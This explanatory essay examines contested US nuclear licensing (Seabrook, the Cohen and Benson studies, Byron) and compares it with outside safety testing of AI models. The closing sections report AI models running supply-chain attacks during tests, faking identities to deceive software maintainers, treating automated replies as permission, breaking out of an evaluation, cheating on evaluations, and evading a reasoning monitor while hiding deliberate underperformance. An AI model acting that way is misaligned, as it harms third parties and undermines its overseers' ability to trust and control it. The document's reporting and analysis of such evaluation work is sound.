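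Financing problems did more damage to the Seabrook nuclear plant than licensing delays did. In 1979 New Hampshire barred its utilities from charging customers for plants that were not yet running, so the plant's lead owner had to borrow to pay interest on its existing debt. It ran short of cash in 1984, construction stopped for several months, and the owners gave up on the second reactor. The first eventually cost over $6 billion, although the original estimate for both had been under $1 billion.

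Seabrook's first reactor was ready for fuel by October 1986. Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts had refused a month earlier to submit evacuation plans for the Massachusetts towns in the 10-mile zone around the plant. The owners prepared their own plan, opponents contested it, and a licensing board approved it in November 1989. The full-power license followed in March 1990, 41 months after the reactor was ready for fuel.

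The scheduling model helps explain why this dispute was so expensive. A hearing on an operating license normally overlaps with construction, which took ten years at Seabrook. Massachusetts withdrew when construction was nearly over, so almost all the time spent on the new plan delayed a finished reactor. The company could not charge its customers for the plant, and in January 1988 it became the first large American utility to file for bankruptcy since the Depression.

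A later challenge at Seabrook did not delay the plant's license extension. Some of the plant's concrete had begun to crack because of a chemical reaction between the cement and the stone in it. C-10, a group based in nearby Massachusetts, disputed the owner's plan for monitoring the damage, and a board agreed to hear the objection. The NRC approved the monitoring program and extended the plant's license in March 2019, six months before the hearing. American law allows the agency to approve a change to an existing license before holding a hearing if it finds that the change raises no significant hazard.

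In August 2020 the board upheld the monitoring program but added conditions to it. The hearing had not delayed the owner, and the plant had operated for 17 months under terms that the board considered too weak.

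## What contested licensing changed in reactor safety and licensing time

Shoreham and Seabrook became famous because so much went wrong there, so they are a poor guide to how opposition affected the average plant. The economists Linda Cohen and Andrew Benson have each compared large numbers of American reactors. Cohen studied how objections affected the time utilities waited for construction permits. Benson studied whether reactors with longer reviews, or more opposition from state governments, had fewer mishaps once they were running.

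### Cohen's 116 reactors

In 1978 the Carter administration sent Congress a bill to speed up reactor licensing. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Facilitating the Nuclear Alternative* (1978), the bill's main aim was to overhaul the NRC's trial-type proceedings, which critics had long blamed for delay. Cohen checked that complaint against the agency's published decisions. She recorded intervenors' objections and the outcome of each for 116 reactors whose owners had applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974, leaving out extra units at the same site with identical histories.

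Most applicants faced some opposition, but it was often weak. Of the 92 permit cases that ended before 1977, 18 percent were uncontested and 33 percent had a major intervenor, meaning a well-funded group. In the rest, the opponents were mostly states, some of which only observed, or people who lived near the plant.

Cohen sorted the objections into six subjects and graded each one by its final outcome, so an objection upheld at first but rejected on appeal counts as a loss. She then estimated how many more months a permit took when the hearing covered a given subject, compared with other applications from the same year. Standard errors are in parentheses, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

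| Subject of the objection | Number | Rejected or set aside | Major change granted | Months added to the permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form and scope of the environmental review | 25 | 21 | 2 | 6.4 (3.4) |
| Physical effects on the environment, such as warm cooling water | 22 | 14 | 2 | −2.2 (2.9) |
| Safety in normal operation | 24 | 20 | 0 | 0.5 (3.3) |
| Accidents | 18 | 18 | 0 | 11.2 (3.5) |
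| Quality assurance, evacuation and security | 14 | 14 | 0 | 7.1 (3.2) |
| Hearing procedure | 40 | 21 | 1 | −3.7 (2.9) |

Intervenors raised 103 objections, not counting complaints about procedure, and the boards rejected or set aside 87 of them. Benson counts 89, because the entries in the published table don't quite match its subtotals. Of the other 16, four won a major change, three won a minor one, and seven led to an order for monitoring or tests. The outcome of two is unclear. Intervenors raised 56 safety objections, and the most they won on any of them was an order for monitoring or tests, which happened four times.

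Intervenors could win a major ruling without changing the plant. At Nine Mile Point 2, in New York, the Environmental Defense Fund argued that the agency had to consider whether energy conservation would make the reactor unnecessary. The board refused, but the commissioners overruled it, which Cohen counted as a major win. The board then considered the evidence and approved the plant, reasoning that the utility could close older, less efficient plants if demand fell short. Soon afterward the utility postponed construction by a year because demand had fallen short.

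Objections about accidents were the least successful and were associated with the longest delays. The boards ruled that all 18 raised generic issues, often after hearing the intervenor's case, yet permits in those cases took about 11 months longer. Objections about quality assurance, evacuation and security followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Procedural complaints, the obvious way for an opponent to stall, were associated with no measurable delay, although 94 percent of the contested cases with a major intervenor included at least one.

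Cohen concluded that the delay came mainly from the staff's own doubts about safety. The boards could have dismissed the accident objections at the outset, but she thought they allowed the argument because neither they nor the staff were sure of the answers. She also thought the discussion made reviews slower and more careful, so proposals to shorten licensing might threaten safety.

Her data fit that explanation but don't exclude others. Objections about accidents were common while the agency was rewriting its criteria for emergency cooling, and the staff would probably have hesitated over plants caught between the old and new rules even if nobody had objected. At Catawba, where the permit took 35 months, the intervenors' case on emergency cooling failed, but the staff and the board were worried about the same system, and the utility needed an exemption from the new criteria. The staff may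 also have spent some of the extra months defending conclusions they had already reached, which would have delayed the permit without making the plant safer.

The year an application was filed affected licensing time more than any single objection did. By Cohen's estimates, an uncontested application filed in 1966 would take about 15 months, and the same application filed in 1970 about 29, because the number of applications had risen sharply and the *Calvert Cliffs* ruling required new environmental reviews. Individual cases from 1970 fit this fairly well: five uncontested applications took 30 months on average, and six contested ones took 40.

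The gap between contested and uncontested cases stays at about 10 months without the slowest case in each group. Opponents did not cause the main delay at Limerick in Pennsylvania, the slowest contested case, which waited mainly for a river commission to approve its cooling water. Forked River in New Jersey, the slowest uncontested case, spent 26 months waiting for the agency to assemble a licensing board.

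Opponents could also delay plants they never contested. No private group intervened against the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors at Hartsville, Tennessee, but the permit took 32 months. Congress's auditors thought seven of those months unnecessary. The agency took 33 days to publish a short notice, and the licensing board took more than a year to begin the hearing. The agency also stopped issuing permits for about three months after opponents won a court ruling in other cases. Cohen found little sign that uncontested applications took longer in years with more contested cases, though she considered her data too crude for a refined test.

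Cohen's doctoral thesis on the same cases, *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), instead emphasized her conclusions that public participation had a major effect on licensing and that the longest delays raised the cost of a plant by up to 10 percent. She blamed the agency's inability to settle how much risk of a catastrophic accident was acceptable.

The two accounts are compatible if the opponents started the arguments and the agency's uncertainty kept them going, but they suggest different remedies. More research would help staff who don't know how a plant will behave, but not an agency that knows the risk and can't say whether it is acceptable, so the thesis called on Congress to address that question.

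Victor Gilinsky (2008), an NRC commissioner from 1975 to 1984, also found it hard to name plants that frivolous hearings had delayed. He called the industry's belief in such delays an enduring myth and thought it had led the NRC to spend decades trying to sideline the public. He is a critic of the industry, but he observed the cases closely.

### Benson's 115 reactors

By the time Benson studied the reactors, they had decades of operating records. In a 2022 conference paper, he first examined what had lengthened their reviews. He counted the documents that each state's government had filed in a reactor's case, then compared reactors whose reviews had begun in the same year, adjusting for size, ownership and interruptions to construction.

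States filed nothing in 68 percent of construction permit cases, but they filed an average of 28 documents in each operating license case. Operating license reviews were about 9 percent longer when a state's filings were one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between 10 documents and 60). That is more than seven months of the 82-month average review for applications filed after the *Calvert Cliffs* ruling. The 9 percent estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 43 reactors whose owners applied in 1975 or later, the same increase in filings was associated with a review 31 percent longer.

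Changes to the application were associated with a much larger difference in review time. A one-standard-deviation increase in amendments to the final safety analysis report was associated with a 29 percent longer review. A utility generally amends this report because the staff have found it incomplete or the design inadequate, so the result supports Cohen's view that the substance of the review took most of the time. But a longer review also leaves more time for amendments, which may explain part of the association.

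Benson then examined safety, using the monthly number of licensee event reports from 115 reactors through 2020. Operators must send the NRC such a report when, for example, a safety system fails, the reactor shuts down unexpectedly, or the plant exceeds an operating limit. The same reporting criteria have applied to every plant since 1984. The data contain 45,235 observations, more than half of them zero. Benson controlled for each reactor's age and size, the experience of the firms that built it, its state's politics, and the number of reports from similar reactors.

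Reactors whose operating license reviews took 1 percent longer filed about 0.4 percent fewer reports, though this estimate ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 percent when Benson changed the method. By the 0.4 percent estimate, a reactor whose review took 60 months would file about 15 percent fewer reports than a similar one whose review took 40. The average review grew from 21 months before *Calvert Cliffs* to 82 for applications filed after it, and Benson calculates that an increase of that size corresponds to 42 percent fewer reports.

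The amount of state intervention showed no such relationship. Reviews tended to be longer when states filed more documents, but the reactors involved reported neither more nor fewer events, whether or not the calculation included review length. The number of amendments made no measurable difference either.

The length of the construction permit review also had no visible relationship to the plants' later records, even though Cohen linked extra months of review to accident objections. A company waiting for a permit today might lose roughly $3 million a month, or about $30 million over 11 months.

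Benson suggests that hearings on construction permits dealt mostly with basic design questions that all plants shared, while the operating license review set limits and procedures for each plant. He has not tested this idea, which would require comparing the contents of the licenses.

State opposition also seems to have had more to do with politics than with the condition of particular reactors. After the *Calvert Cliffs* ruling, states with more liberal policies or voters filed far more documents in operating license cases. Their main objection was often that the area could not be evacuated, as at Shoreham, and running the reactor better would not have fixed that. Benson's finding covers only state governments. He did not count filings by citizens' groups, which raised many of the technical objections, so his result doesn't show that their interventions were useless.

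What operators learned after licensing mattered far more than the length of the licensing reviews. Operators filed 97 percent fewer reports per reactor in 2020 than in 1984. They filed about 17 percent fewer for reactors that regulated utilities had sold or transferred to independent power companies than for other reactors, perhaps because the new owners lost more money when a plant shut down.

Outside scrutiny may help at this stage too. Reactors filed 7 or 8 percent fewer reports for each standard deviation by which their state's policies were more liberal, although states have no authority over reactor safety. In California, a 1988 settlement of a dispute over who should pay for the Diablo Canyon plant led to an independent safety committee, which investigates and holds public meetings but cannot give the company orders. Benson describes the committee as one way state politics might affect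 a running plant, but does not claim that it caused the difference in reports.

### Why the comparisons cannot prove cause

Comparing contested plants with uncontested ones can mislead because opponents don't choose plants at random. Suppose an ordinary reactor would generate four event reports a year and a badly designed one would generate eight. If opponents contest the bad one and the hearing forces repairs that bring it down to four, a researcher who compared the two would find no difference and might conclude that the opponents had achieved nothing. A researcher could also credit opponents with too much if groups mostly contest plants near wealthy, well-organized towns and the owners there happen to be more careful.

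Review length is also hard to interpret, because the agency timed operating license cases to end when construction did, so a long review can mean that the plant took a long time to build. Slow building may reflect a lack of money, careful work, or repairs to bad work, and each would affect safety differently. When Benson also controlled for construction cost and time, the estimate barely changed. But he had no direct data on construction quality, and he doesn't claim to have shown that longer reviews made reactors safer.

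A comparison between plants also can't detect a gain that all of them share. If the 1973 emergency cooling criteria halved the risk of a cooling failure at every plant, contested and uncontested reactors would have improved equally. Both studies may therefore have missed the largest effect that intervenors had on safety.

A count of reports also gives a missed test the same weight as a dangerous failure. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole nearly through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. That defect matters more than hundreds of routine reports, and a reactor with few reports could still have one like it. Benson suggests that researchers study rarer, more serious events, although so few have occurred that it would be hard to tell a pattern from chance.

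Finally, operating records don't cover plants that were never built, so they can't show any safety gained when opposition helped stop a reactor at a dangerous site. According to Benson, the agency never made a final refusal, and utilities withdrew every application that did not end in a license. One of the withdrawn projects was a reactor planned for Bodega Bay, California, close to the San Andreas Fault, which the utility gave up in 1964 after local protests and an unfavorable view from the agency's staff.

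### The improvements that intervenors claim

Individual cases can show safety improvements that the statistics miss. *Safety Second* (1985) is the Union of Concerned Scientists' review of the NRC's first ten years. According to *Public Safety Improvements* (2016), by the organization's former nuclear expert David Lochbaum, the review credited interventions in licensing cases with 13 safety improvements at individual plants and credited the public with another 13 across the industry.

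The list shows that interventions sometimes had results, but it is weak evidence of how often they did. The Union of Concerned Scientists had taken part in licensing disputes and wrote the report to argue that the NRC was too friendly to the industry. It counted successes but did not say how many interventions had failed, or how many of the 13 problems the staff would have corrected anyway.

Lochbaum reports that in several of the cases, intervenors took up the concerns of whistleblowers who had already gone to the plant's owner or the NRC without success. This suggests that opponents contributed by giving known concerns another chance to be heard.

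Only one of Lochbaum's six more recent examples came from a contested license case. In that case, opponents of a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana won on environmental justice, not reactor safety. In another example, an activist at a public meeting in 2003 objected to a draft rule that would have let plants rely on workers to operate fire-damaged equipment by hand, as long as this was "feasible". He said it was feasible that he might become a nuclear engineer, and the NRC soon dropped the word. In a third, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut formally petitioned the agency about its handling of spent fuel.

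Intervenors have also had support from inside the agency. In 1974, in a case about the River Bend plant in Louisiana, the chairman of an appeal board wrote that public participation could help the hearing process and "on frequent occasions demonstrably has done so". He added that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that boards had examined. Cohen, who quotes the statement, shows that the boards rejected most of those objections. The chairman had reviewed many cases and had no obvious reason to flatter opponents, so his account is good evidence that they raised serious issues, but weaker evidence that a reactor became safer as a result.

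A contested review could change a project substantially even if its opponents did not formally win. Public Service Electric and Gas, a New Jersey utility, first planned its Hope Creek reactors for Newbold Island, in the Delaware River. After a contested review, the agency decided that too many people lived nearby, and the company moved the project downstream. During the second review, a member of the public who was not an intervenor pointed out that ships carrying liquefied natural gas regularly passed the new site. This caused some concern, and the whole case took 57 months. Moving a reactor away from a city reduces the harm from any severe accident, and few equipment changes could match that.

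### The Byron refusal

In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating license for Byron, a nearly finished nuclear plant near Rockford, Illinois. No board had denied one outright before. The intervenors, who included the Rockford League of Women Voters, had argued that the plant's owner, Commonwealth Edison, could not vouch for its contractors' work. The board agreed, mainly because of the electrical contractor, Hatfield Electric, some of whose inspectors had not been properly qualified to check the wiring.

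The NRC staff already knew about the inspectors and had made the company recheck a large sample of their work. They supported the license and were willing to judge the results themselves after the hearing. The licensing board would not leave so important a question to the staff, and it refused the license. In May an appeal board agreed that the evidence did not yet justify a license, but ruled that the licensing board should have held a further hearing instead of refusing. The licensing board then examined the results of the recheck and found the work acceptable in October. The first reactor received a license to load fuel at the end of that month.

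The intervenors found no bad wiring, but they showed that the company had not yet proved the wiring was good. They also got the proof examined in public before the reactor started. This mattered because a plant depends on thousands of cables that are hard to inspect once it is running. The challenge may have delayed the nearly finished reactor by several months, at the stage when delay is most expensive for the owner. All 14 objections on quality assurance, evacuation and security in Cohen's sample had failed, but hers were construction permit cases, decided before contractors had done most of the work that an opponent could criticize.

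The Zimmer plant, near Cincinnati, Ohio, had a similar problem, but nobody had contested its construction permit. In 1982 the commissioners stopped a licensing board from examining new complaints about the quality of the plant's construction, partly because the staff were already investigating. That November the commissioners themselves halted safety-related construction, and the owners later converted the plant to burn coal. The regulator acted on poor workmanship without a contested hearing, though whistleblowers and their supporters had pressed it to investigate.

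### Green's case that participation was a delusion

Harold Green, a law professor at George Washington University, doubted that opponents could achieve much in these proceedings. In *Nuclear Power Licensing and Regulation* (1972), he observed that the agency and the applicant were typically allied against public groups in hearings. He also argued that the ultimate question, how much risk to accept in return for a plant's benefits, was essentially political. He subtitled a later article, published in 1974 though often dated 1973, "The Great Delusion".

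The figures in Cohen's thesis show that intervenors lost almost every substantive objection, and the boards declined to rule on any that concerned accidents. Benson quotes an Ohio lawyer who fought nuclear plants and later compared the opponents to gnats flying around a giant's head. Cohen also agrees with Green that the longest disputes were really about acceptable risk, which a board had no power to settle.

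The disagreement is over whether opponents who lost a licensing case had wasted their effort. Green judged hearings by whether they gave the public a real say in the decision. But an objection that lost in one case could still lead to a new rule, as happened with emergency cooling, or to a court ruling, as at Calvert Cliffs. In both cases the opponents succeeded by taking the issue outside the individual hearing, which suggests that license cases were useful for raising problems but poorly suited to solving them. Success also took several years and, for *Calvert Cliffs*, required a new statute, so a group with a complaint about one plant could not depend on this route.

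Byron is the clearest exception to Green's account, because the board ruled against both the applicant and the staff. But it was a single case ten years later, and the company received its license within the year.

### Whether companies prepare better for a challenge

The prospect of a challenge may lead applicants to correct their designs before they file. Uncontested plants could then benefit as much as contested ones, and neither study would detect the effect. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

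Early applicants don't seem to have prepared very carefully. As of 1978, Cohen reports, the NRC had never approved a construction permit application without requiring changes to the design. According to Benson, utilities so often submitted safety reports with too little detail that the agency wrote some of its first guidance documents to deal with the problem. Companies that feared an opponent's scrutiny could at least have filed complete applications, though perhaps the ones they filed would have been even worse without the threat of a hearing.

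Cohen suggests that the regulator's staff took care to present particularly good cases when intervenors took part, which may have influenced the staff's review even if the intervenors lost. She inferred this from the record and did not measure it. The effect would probably be weaker under the November 2026 rule, because the staff may have to testify before their case is complete.

Some utilities prepared for licensing by changing their designs as little as possible. Licensing several reactors took hardly longer than licensing one, so utilities obtained permits for whole groups at once. In 1978, Carolina Power & Light got permits for four reactors at Shearon Harris, in North Carolina, which it planned to start at two-year intervals from 1984 to 1990. Once a utility had paid to get one design approved, it had little reason to improve the later units. Cohen saw this as a harmful effect of slow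 and uncertain licensing. Repeating a design could also repeat a weakness in every unit, though a familiar design has safety advantages too.

Opposition can also cost a company money without changing the reactor. A 2021 study by Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Alessandro Piazza, which Benson cites, found that state regulators later granted lower rates of return to utilities whose nuclear plants had drawn protests nearby. A utility might respond by running its plants more carefully, or by spending less on them.

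More recently, Righetti and colleagues studied the federal, state and county licensing procedures for Natrium, the sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. They assessed the procedures rather than their effect on the reactor's safety, which nobody could have judged because the reactor isn't running yet. Operating records will also be slow to show how hearings affect safety at newer plants, because only the two Vogtle reactors have started up under a combined license. No statistical method can separate the effect of a hearing from everything else that is different about two reactors at one site.

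The NRC could learn more from its current cases by keeping a dated record of each safety problem, who raised it first and what the applicant changed. At Long Mott, such a record would show whether the staff had asked for a schedule of fuel tests before Waterkeeper objected that it was missing.

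## Testing of AI models by outside evaluators before release

A company doesn't need a license to release a new AI model in the United States or Britain, so there is no application for critics to challenge at a hearing. The nearest equivalent to the NRC's staff review is a set of tests that the developer runs itself or invites outsiders to run. The developer then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

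### Who tests a model, and on what terms

The developer's own employees do most of the testing. OpenAI's staff rate each model under the company's Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, with Critical at the top. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, a Critical rating for cybersecurity (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also decided which safeguards that rating required.

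Internal tests can stop a release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that OpenAI dropped the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized limits and telling users accurately what it had done.

Outside evaluators test AI models by invitation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has examined models before release since 2024 under voluntary agreements. Its American counterpart, a unit of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026, when the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

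OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American center, CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The center had early access and continued testing after the release. Its experts combined two new security flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent into an attack that worked about half the time.

The center also has a role in a federal framework for testing models before release, which the White House finalized on August 3, 2026. The framework is voluntary and focuses on models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The government did not disclose the framework document, its measures or its starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White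 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Private evaluators work under contracts with the developers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It received two versions of the model and the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI systems, had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days.

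| Evaluator | Access and time | Who publishes | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own teams | Everything, for as long as managers allow | The company | Yes, if managers agree |
| AISI, on GPT-6 Astra | Model and raw reasoning, with cyber safeguards off; limited time | OpenAI in summary, then AISI after the release | No |
| CAISSI | Early access under voluntary agreements | The center, until it stopped publishing its reports in 2026 | No |
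| METR, on GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions of the model, with raw reasoning | METR, with OpenAI's approval | No |
| Apollo, on GPT-6 Astra | Near-final model for three days, with raw reasoning for two | OpenAI in summary | No |

Testing an AI model before release can still be too late to prevent harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before release is an inadequate way to manage the risk, because companies already use their models internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A reactor poses almost no radiation risk until its owner loads the fuel, so a license review can wait until then, but an AI model may need its first outside review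 before its developer's staff start using it.

### The UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's best-documented test grew out of accidents during its own cybersecurity testing in July 2026, when models tried to compromise real people and organizations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and deceived people who maintain software there.

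AISI built a new evaluation around cases of this kind, in which a model attacks the supply chain by planting malicious code in software that other people use. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a hard cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the network by writing the response to every command, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. AISI then checked whether GPT-6 Astra had attacked software outside the exercise.

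OpenAI's system card reports that AISI saw attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. With only two attacks observed, the true rate under the more explicit instructions could be as high as about 1.5 percent. Even at 0.4 percent, 10,000 similar tasks would produce about 40 attacks if nothing else stopped them.

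The model made up identities, earned developers' trust with useful contributions, and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

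AISI published its full report on September 28, 25 days after the release. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. People deciding on release day whether to use the model had only the lower figure of 12 percent, which may come from a different set of runs or way of counting.

The main reason to doubt the result is that GPT-6 Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they attacked it. AISI thought GPT-6 Astra might attempt the same thing outside a test.

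### Two sets of tests, two rankings

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In one test, OpenAI hid a second target in the equipment around a nearly impossible hacking exercise to see whether a model that got stuck would attack that target.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an attack on outside software | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked the hidden target | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
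| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |

These tests measure different behaviors, so the results don't contradict each other. GPT-6 Astra may have learned to leave alone the kind of target its developer had in mind but not the kind AISI tried. OpenAI said that it had not trained the model on the hidden-target test and that the zero did not prove the model would respect every boundary. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's results would have expected the new model to do better on AISI's test. AISI's different method revealed something that more runs of OpenAI's tests might never have shown. An opponent who doesn't use the regulator's computer codes is preferable for the same reason.

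Apollo found low rates of misbehavior in GPT-6 Astra but concluded that they were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often suspected a test and Apollo had so little time to evaluate it. At the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned in 50.6 percent of samples that it might be in a test. Engineers have faced a milder form of this problem before. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only when they detected a test. GPT-6 Astra's developer had not programmed it to behave differently during tests, but evaluators have similar difficulty knowing what the results mean.

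### What OpenAI did with the findings

OpenAI printed AISI's summary, including the attacks, in the system card and released the model the same day. The company argued that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably did what its developers intended. OpenAI also relied on two safeguards that AISI's test had not included: programs called classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, and a system that monitors the model for misbehavior whenever it uses tools.

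This may have been an adequate answer. AISI agreed that the standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, and a test with them switched off can't show how often an attack would get through. But AISI had not finished testing the model's ability to evade monitoring. It ran out of time for the tests in which the model acts on its own, and reported on only some of the abilities that evasion would require.

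AISI estimated that without writing out any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals less when the model needs to write less of it. GPT-6 Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests found that when GPT-6 Astra was told to hide deliberate underperformance, it usually evaded a monitor that read only its reasoning.

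An NRC reviewer could withhold the safety evaluation until the results of a safeguard test arrived, whereas AISI could only record that its tests were incomplete.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised on September 12 to do the same. By early December, Anthropic's arrangement was running and OpenAI had signed agreements for a narrower one.

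Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should examine a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

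In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model design. METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks and incidents. Anthropic can't veto these assessments, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

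Only METR has these terms. Anthropic has three levels of outside evaluator, and those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom bank regulators station in the largest banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Early results will be hard to judge because METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it had employee-level access. METR published two more such reviews, on October 20 and November 5.

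OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with Apollo, METR and two research organizations, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will examine specific claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but considers the terms weaker than Altman's promise, because each team gets only the access that OpenAI thinks its evaluation needs.

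Apollo's publishing terms at OpenAI are also more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Outside testing works only if employees are willing to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC article, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the fall for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Internal memos and candid staff were the opponents' best sources in the emergency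 cooling hearings, and an evaluator inside a laboratory needs the same kind of help.

### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. The strongest law is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to examine it. It can also require access to the source code if necessary. It can make a company restrict or withdraw a model and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

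The EU does not license models, though, so a company can release one without waiting for the Commission's approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice that comes closer to a review before release, but Meta did not. Companies that follow the code send the Commission a safety report at about the time of release and, with some exceptions, use independent evaluators.

| Measure | Force | Main requirement |
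|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | A published safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Published safety plans and prompt incident reports |
| Illinois audit requirement | Law, with audits from 2028 | Audits of AI developers |
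| Federal testing framework | Voluntary since August 2026 | Tests of hacking ability before release |
| White House accord | Voluntary since September 2026 | Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator |

The New York legislature first passed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's law, which relies on disclosure. A disclosure law can punish a company that hides a test result or misdescribes its safety plan, but a company that publishes a bad result and releases the model anyway may have complied.

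An audit requirement also needs auditors the public can trust. California legislators have tried to address this with two bills. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state recognize private organizations that certify AI systems at developers' request. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow standards of conduct. Neither bill was designed to let certifiers or auditors block a release.

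President Trump presented the White House accord on September 29, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. It encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator but does not settle how the auditor would be funded or what access it would have. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". OpenAI described its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, so the accord may have helped produce them, although Altman had already promised more.

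### How close this comes to an independent regulator's staff

The evaluators' strongest point is their tools. Like the NRC's reviewers, AISI doesn't have to rely on the developer's methods, because it writes its own tests. For one test, it worked with an American security firm to build a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. CAISSI and the company Scale AI have developed a new set of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that they withhold the data so that models can't learn the answers in advance.

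These tools are new and sometimes fail. A configuration error in AISI's simulated network let the models skip part of the intended defenses. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's accident that month also shows that an evaluator can put the public at risk, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had such incidents.

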